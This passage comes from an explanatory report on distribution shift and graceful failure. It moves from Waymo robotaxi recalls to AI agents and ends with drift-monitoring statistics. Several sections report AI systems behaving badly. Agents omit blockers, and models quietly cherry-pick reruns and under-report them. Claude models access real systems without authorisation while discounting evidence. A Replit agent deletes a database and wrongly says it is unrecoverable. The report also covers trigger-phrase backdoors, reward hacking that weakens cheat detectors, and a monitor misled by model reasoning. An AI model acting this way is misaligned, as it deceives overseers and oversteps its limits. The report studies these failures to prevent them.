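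Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software was also involved, because it determined when the cars requested help and where they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3 of driving automation, where a person is the fallback, and not at level 4. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

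Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It told the hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency, but it would not say how many extra people it had hired. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

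Fewer confirmation checks shorten the queue but also remove a chance for a person to catch a mistake. The protection lost depends on how often remote staff had corrected a car. None of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Slowing down for a flood

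On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes a defect in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because the car already had the relevant information and the fault was in how it responded.

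The report does not explain why Waymo's software slowed the car without stopping it. One possible reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road may be hit from behind. If the water is shallow, slowing down is a reasonable compromise between that risk and the risk of driving through water at speed, but it does not prevent the car from losing control in deep water.

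Waymo narrowed the operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 11 May the regulator acknowledged the recall in a letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which notes that the final remedy was still in development.

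The interim measure keeps most cars away from floodwater only if Waymo can predict where water will collect. A car that encounters a flood outside the restricted times and places still runs the old software.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. In April 2026, its cars started driving into construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | What Waymo or the state did next |
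|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to recognise closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo issued an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

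NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also written by Waymo, describes the first 13 entries. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they passed between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the defect to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a manoeuvre meant to avoid danger took the car into a place where people might be working, much as Cruise's pullover had made a crash worse.

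In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, a passenger described one of the May entries into a construction zone. The car tried to merge into other lanes, went through the cones and then sped up, while a highway patrol car chased it and an officer shouted for it to stop. Waymo's remote staff answer requests from cars but do not watch them continuously. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request, so this fallback offers little protection against silent failures.

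Waymo's June software update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

From 1 October, Waymo cars entered closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the new recall report, NHTSA number 26E086. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but on 9 November three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. On 10 November, another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

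California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo went further and stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on city streets continued, which made this a graceful degradation of the whole service, although it came after the regulator had acted.

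Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 cars, which include both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

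### Why one fix did not cover the next case

The April and May entries had the same result but began differently. A list of planned closures can keep cars off a ramp in Phoenix, but it can't stop a car from driving between cones to avoid something else. In Koopman's terms, "construction zone" may cover many rare kinds of event, each needing its own repair. The public reports don't give enough detail to show whether the autumn entries were new kinds of event or old ones that the June repair had failed to prevent.

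The counts also can't show whether the June update helped. Waymo's fleet was growing, so 11 entries could be a lower rate per freeway mile than the earlier 13. To judge the update, outsiders would need to know how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they passed correctly. But the update did not make the problem rare enough, since the company had to take its cars off freeways again in November.

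Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet can repeat an error several times before anyone intervenes. If staff had blocked the stretch of road for every car after the first entry on each of those days, some of the later entries might not have happened.

After the June recall, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that more incidents had followed each time. Koopman concluded that temporary restrictions on where cars drive are hard to get right because unexpected situations keep arising.

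This criticism applies more to some restrictions than to others. "No freeways" is easy to enforce with a map. "No roads that are likely to flood" depends on a forecast, which can be wrong, and "no ramps with planned closures" depends on a list, which can be incomplete. A narrow restriction preserves more of the service but needs separate evidence that it works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations regulators were examining in November 2026 came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

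The second recall of 19 November concerns a similar mistake. A car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. The car apparently did not stay stopped once the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it. In both cases the software needed a better rule for when to end a stop.

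### What the crash statistics can show

Despite these incidents, Waymo has a strong safety record. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, the company compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer injury crashes. Its figures vary by outcome and place. In San Francisco, for example, it reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

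Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over 270 million miles. A fleet with 82% fewer would cause about 37. Random variation in a count of 37 is roughly plus or minus 12, so the reduction would be between about 76% and 88%. This is only an illustration, since Waymo counts crashes, not injuries, and compares them with benchmarks for its own cities. Deaths are so much rarer that the same mileage provides much weaker evidence about them.

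The choice of comparison affects the result more than chance does. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are and understates Waymo's advantage. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving an old car without automatic braking. Waymo's figure is therefore evidence that its service causes fewer injuries than average drivers would on similar roads, but not that its cars do better than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

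An average can also hide poor performance in unusual conditions. Suppose that on 1% of its miles a robotaxi has ten times the human rate of injury crashes, and on the other 99% it has 8% of the human rate. If human risk is the same in both conditions, the overall rate is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.08 ≈ 0.18

which is again 82% lower than the human rate. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are that bad in any condition. But the headline figure would look the same if they were. Replacing human drivers would still prevent many injuries in this example, so the average remains the right figure for someone who wants to know whether the service reduces injuries overall. An engineer who wants to know whether the fallbacks work needs separate figures for construction zones, floods and outages.

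Most of the harm in the blackout would not appear in crash statistics. These statistics don't count an ambulance delayed 40 minutes behind a stalled car, or a robotaxi that endangers a crew by driving through a construction zone but hits nobody. The number of such incidents can also grow faster than the fleet, as the backlog calculation shows, and a crash rate per mile doesn't account for how cars affect one another.

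Outside researchers have mostly asked for more information of this kind. Smith praises Waymo's academic work but wants the company to explain what happened in each incident, what it still doesn't know, and when and how it has made the changes it promised. Koopman asks how many other problems have had a quick fix without a recall or a news story.

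## How do language models and AI agents fail on unfamiliar tasks?

It is hard to say which requests are out-of-distribution for a language model, because users can type anything and the model's training text covers much of the public internet. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can describe its operating conditions in terms of roads, speeds and weather.

Some requests are unfamiliar because the world has changed since the training cutoff, the date after which the developer collected no more text. For example, after an election changes the prime minister, the question "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer, but nothing in its wording signals the change. This is concept shift. A search tool helps if the model uses it. Rare formats, such as a badly scanned table of ordinary contract terms, are closer to covariate shift. A task's length can also make it unfamiliar. An agent is a model that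 acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Ten hours into a task, it is working from a long record of its own actions and mistakes, and few training documents resemble such a record.

Reinforcement learning adds another difference between training and deployment. In this stage, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Grading is easiest for tasks with a clear check, such as code that has to pass tests. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and no test, and some are impossible, for example because a file is missing. If nearly all the training tasks had solutions, the model has had little practice at reporting that a task can't be done.

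### Has scale dissolved the problem or moved it?

One view is that the largest models are trained on so much data that few tasks are unfamiliar to them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules players must discover, was designed to resist memorisation. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Anthropic's Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, and no training set could have contained that proof beforehand.

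The opposing view is that the difficulty has moved to tasks whose success is hard to check. A new mathematical proof resembles the tasks used in reinforcement learning because a computer can verify it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and project planning. The two leading models averaged 65% when judged by the standards the group applies to people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

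Open-ended work may be harder even when it's familiar, so these results don't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the shortfall came from the difficulty of carrying out the idea.

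The first view is largely right about unusual photographs, puzzles and exam questions, but the second fits the evidence better for agents. However, a user who sees a model do very well on problems with checkable answers may reasonably expect the same on a vague request, and that expectation makes the remaining failures easier to miss.

### Why models guess

When a language model doesn't know something, it often produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to both main stages of training.

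The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compared producing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Take an equal mix of true statements and random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. If the birthday of an obscure person is absent from the training text, the model can't sort true dates from false ones, so err_sort is close to ½. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, almost every birthday it states for such people will be false.

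A related result uses the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But pretraining would penalise such a model for imitating its training text poorly.

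Later training could teach the model to decline, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats declining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if

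p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means p > t

This is Chow's rule expressed as a marking scheme. At t = 0.75, for example, an error loses three points. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published figures for two of its models on a set of short factual questions, which show how much the choice of scoring matters.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
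| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

The ordinary score puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

New benchmark scores may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones, and that using a language model as the grader makes this worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match every computable truth on all inputs. That proof is about giving the right answer every time, so a model could still decline when it can tell it is likely to be wrong. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have useful internal signals of their own uncertainty.

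### What AbstentionBench found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption as abstention, as well as saying "I don't know". One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the training cutoff. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted necessary information from standard problems. Another language model judged whether each response abstained from answering, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

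Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown to almost none on a medical dataset with missing details. Across versions of Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size had almost no effect on abstention on average. On questions about recent events, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones.

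Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally improved accuracy but reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) helped, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

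These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), suggests that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. It proposes monitoring for this signal while the model is reasoning and intervening when it appears. This would be much easier than teaching a model to recognise unsolvable problems from scratch.

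Newer models still differ in how well they judge their own knowledge, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did in the test with buried evidence. Developers have also changed how models handle missing information. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In the coding tool Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and it waits for the user before making consequential decisions. This design supports graceful failure well because one missing fact no longer stops the whole task, but it works only if the model detects that the fact is missing.

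### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour on apparently unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or AI.

The team then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included praise for dictators and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6%, so an ordinary user would notice misaligned answers less than 20% of the time.

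Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it mattered.

In another version, the replies contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An ordinary safety test would have missed the problem unless the testers happened to use the phrase.

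One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate a malicious or careless one. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this. It identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, and changing the pattern's strength made misaligned answers more or less common. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, which suggests that the model had not lost what it had learned before. A general rule such as "give harmful answers" may also be easier to learn than "give harmful answers only in code". If so, this resembles the tendency of image classifiers to learn simple features.

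Other groups produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion parameters. The researchers designed all these datasets to be harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic researchers published in November 2025, studied conditions closer to ordinary development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other situations. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to weaken code meant to detect such cheating.

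The researchers then applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Safety training can therefore suffer from distribution shift too, and a model's good behaviour in chats is weak evidence that it will behave well in long tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model given this permission still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared, much as it had when the insecure code was for a class.

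### When the skill survives and the aim does not

A model can also keep its abilities in new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

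When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured the intended aim. This is underspecification, but it affects the agent's behaviour rather than predicted labels. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which two aims to separate.

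An agent that loses its competence usually gets stuck or does something obviously useless, but one that stays competent can cause much more harm. Suppose a company trains an agent to reduce unpaid invoices, and in training the only way to do so was to collect the money. If the agent later gets permission to edit the accounts, it might just produce an error message if it is clumsy, but if it is skilled, it could mark every invoice as paid and leave the books consistent.

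The CoinRun network may have learned only a habit of moving right rather than a goal, but the harm is the same either way. Language models have an advantage over the game-playing agent because a user can state the aim in words. However, training rewards what a grader scores highly, which during training usually matches what a user would want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and concluded that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pleasing an AI grader, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of mixed feedback, not an experiment, but it is the pattern to expect if training never separated pleasing the grader from doing what the user wants.

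### A hundred steps at 99%

Agents make many decisions in a row, so small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%. If unfamiliar conditions lower p to 0.97, a drop that a short test could easily miss, the chance falls to about 5%.

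Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it catches 90% of its errors and retries those steps, that chance rises to about 90%, roughly what it would be if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

The steps are not independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the facts for a long but simple task, so the models only had to execute it. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the record already contained earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each step largely avoided it.

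### Stopping gracefully

An agent stops gracefully if it halts when it can't properly continue, reports the obstacle, and leaves the work in a recoverable state. Suppose an agent has to update 400 customer records from two spreadsheets, each covering 200, and the second is missing. A graceful stop would leave the first 200 records updated and the rest untouched, with a message that names the missing file and lists the changes. If the agent instead halts halfway through a record without a message, someone has to check all 400. It is worse if the agent fills in the other 200 records with plausible values and reports success, because nobody knows that those records need checking.

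Agents released in 2026 have had particular trouble reporting what they couldn't do, sometimes even as their actions improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists these tests under "Blocker Deception". Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes early users' complaints about unproductive loops and tasks declared complete too early, although OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed last-minute improvements.

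Epoch AI's experiment shows how a report can mislead without a direct falsehood. Owen and Bye gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Selecting results this way makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean.

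The models' reasoning showed that they had recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work behind them or how little the methods achieved. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. A person had to check everything, which removed much of the benefit of using an agent.

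### Discounting the evidence

Some agents fail by continuing long after they should have stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

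The models encountered many signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic first thought they had made an honest mistake, since they kept referring to a simulation in their reasoning. After further analysis, it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. In the most serious case, separate copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise the evidence as real when shown it piece by piece, without the rest of the task. When Anthropic reran that case with stronger evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

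Like the Waymo car that slowed for floodwater and then drove in, the model had the relevant information but responded to it wrongly. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But the behaviour had not shown up in its tests before release, which had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within the allowed limits.

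In a simulation of the most serious case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate may not predict what they would do in a real one.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a similar problem. GPT-5.6 was more prone than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, according to its system card. OpenAI later built a test with difficult or impossible tasks to see whether a model would go beyond its permitted targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable across settings. A model may also behave better because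 it recognises that it is being tested.

### Permissions, checkpoints and undo

An agent's judgment can fail in new conditions, so the surrounding software should limit what the agent can do, most directly through permissions. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't corrupt the data, however badly it misunderstands the task. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

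Permission can also depend on the action itself. When Anthropic replayed the three main incidents, the automatic filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of them. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. A check on an agent should therefore rely as little as possible on the agent's own account of the situation.

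People asked to approve every action an agent takes soon start approving requests without reading them, so this safeguard is weaker in practice than in theory. Restricting the agent to certain files and network addresses in advance reduces the number of requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in the company's own use. This figure doesn't measure accidents, but people are more likely to give the remaining requests proper attention.

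A checkpoint is a saved state to which the agent can return. Suppose an agent needs 100 correct steps and notices every error at once. Without checkpoints it has to start again after each error, while with one every ten steps it loses at most the current block. The expected number of steps to complete a block of n is (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p), which gives these totals:

| Success rate per step | Start again from the beginning | Checkpoint every ten steps |
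|---|---|---|
| 99% | 173 steps | 106 steps |
| 97% | 668 steps | 119 steps |

Checkpoints save far more work when conditions are unfamiliar, but this assumes that the agent notices its errors. An unnoticed error is saved in the next checkpoint, so it is worth keeping older checkpoints too.

Undo reverses actions that have already affected something outside the agent. *STRATUS* (2025), a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, reverses any attempted repair that makes the service worse, then tries another. It solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, but the systems differed in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to undo.

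An undo function also needs to work without the agent's help. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to make changes. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not damage live data.

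A person's approval is most worth the delay for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a file. Better instructions can help when agents leave obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the number of obstacles its new models omitted. A program can also compare the report with the log of what the agent did and flag any failed command or missing file that the report doesn't mention.

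## How is shift noticed and handled after release?

After release, a system's operators see its inputs first and its outputs a moment later. Correct answers may take weeks or months to arrive, and reports of harm usually come last. Waiting for this later, better evidence exposes more people to any fault. Besides detecting a shift, someone must decide what to monitor, pass on the alarm, find the cause and change the system, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field.

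### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks one input at a time. A monitor can also compare a batch of recent inputs with a batch from training, which can reveal changes too small to make any single input look strange. The usual method is a two-sample test, which calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. The monitor raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold, often 5%.

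For a single number, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of a batch with values of z or less. Suppose the gap is largest at age 50, with 40% of the old patients and 28% of the new ones at or below it, so Z is 0.12. With 100 patients in each batch, Z has to exceed about 0.19 for an alarm, so there is none. With 1,000 in each, the limit is 0.06 and the same gap triggers an alarm. With a million, it is 0.002, and the test will flag differences that no doctor would care about.

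Testing each of a model's 100 input features for shift at the 5% level would raise about five false alarms at every check, even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Repeated checks cause the same problem, since one daily test at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year.

Images have too many pixels for this to work well, so researchers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing so on handwritten digits and small photographs. Running one test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, which a developer already has, worked best overall. Training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones did badly with 100 new images or fewer. The table shows how often the best method detected a change, averaged over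 cases where the change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned.

| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Large rotations, movements and zooms | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Missing some faint noise may not matter, but the last row is label shift, which sometimes went undetected even with 10,000 images.

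Tests can also flag harmless changes. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from angles within one half of a full turn, and the new ones showed them from the other half. The test easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even flagged the standard division of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that methods that compare distributions need no labels, but the shifts they find may not affect performance.

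A few well-chosen labels can help separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues used the second classifier to find the images least like the old ones, then checked the model's answers on those. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

Like detectors that judge single inputs, these tests can't detect pure concept shift. Output tests can also miss two changes that cancel out. The screening test from the first section raises alarms for 13.5% of people when 10% have the disease. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% while its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, it would still raise alarms for 13.5%.

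### Estimating the new mix of cases

Under pure label shift, a monitor can estimate the new mix of cases from the model's outputs, as with the screening test's alarm rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of new patients, and then in January it flags 5%. To estimate the real rate, they use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. For every possible answer a,

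share of cases given answer a = Σ over classes y of P(a|y) × new share of class y

Suppose held-out data show that the model flags 60% of people with pneumonia and 0.04% of everyone else. If p is the share with pneumonia in January, then

0.05 = 0.6p + 0.0004(1 − p)

so p is about 8.3%. The true rate is higher than the share flagged because the model misses 40% of cases. With more classes there is one equation per class, and solving them means inverting the matrix.

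The model can be biased or badly calibrated, but it must respond differently to different classes. In this example, a sampling error in the share flagged becomes about 1.7 times as large in the estimate of p. With a weak model that flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, it would become ten times as large. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with another, which finds the mix of classes that best explains the model's output probabilities. The second method uses more of the information in each output, but it depends on good calibration because it treats those probabilities as correct.

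Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before and that every class was present in the training data. Suppose pneumonia is still at 0.1% in January, but a new scanner has raised the false-alarm rate to 5%. The model again flags about 5% of patients, and the calculation again gives a rate of about 8%, which is more than 80 times the true rate. A doctor could tell the two situations apart by checking 20 flagged patients. Nearly all of them would have pneumonia in the outbreak, while probably none would with the new scanner.

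### The price of labels

Correct answers measure accuracy directly, so they can reveal any kind of shift that makes the model worse, including concept shift. The main problem is how many a monitor needs. Suppose a model was 95% accurate at release and its owner wants to notice a fall to 92%. Let p₀ = 0.05 be the old error rate and p₁ = 0.08 the new one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, the number of labelled cases is

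n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which is about 380. A clinic that labels 20 cases a week needs 19 weeks. If a specialist spends ten minutes on each case, that is about 64 hours of work.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3,120 | 156 |
| 92% | 380 | 19 |
| 90% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 85% | 43 | 2 |

Any delay in obtaining the labels adds to this time. If the label records whether a patient was alive after 90 days, the 19 weeks become almost 32. The same arithmetic applied in *Available Guardrails*, whose monitor missed most small concept shifts.

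A sequential chart avoids waiting for a full batch. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S and updates it after each labelled case:

new S = max(0, old S + score)

Each result's score is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 92% accuracy than at 95%. An error scores ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, and a correct answer scores ln(0.92/0.95), or −0.032, so one error outweighs almost 15 correct answers. Keeping the total at zero or above prevents a long good period from pushing it far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

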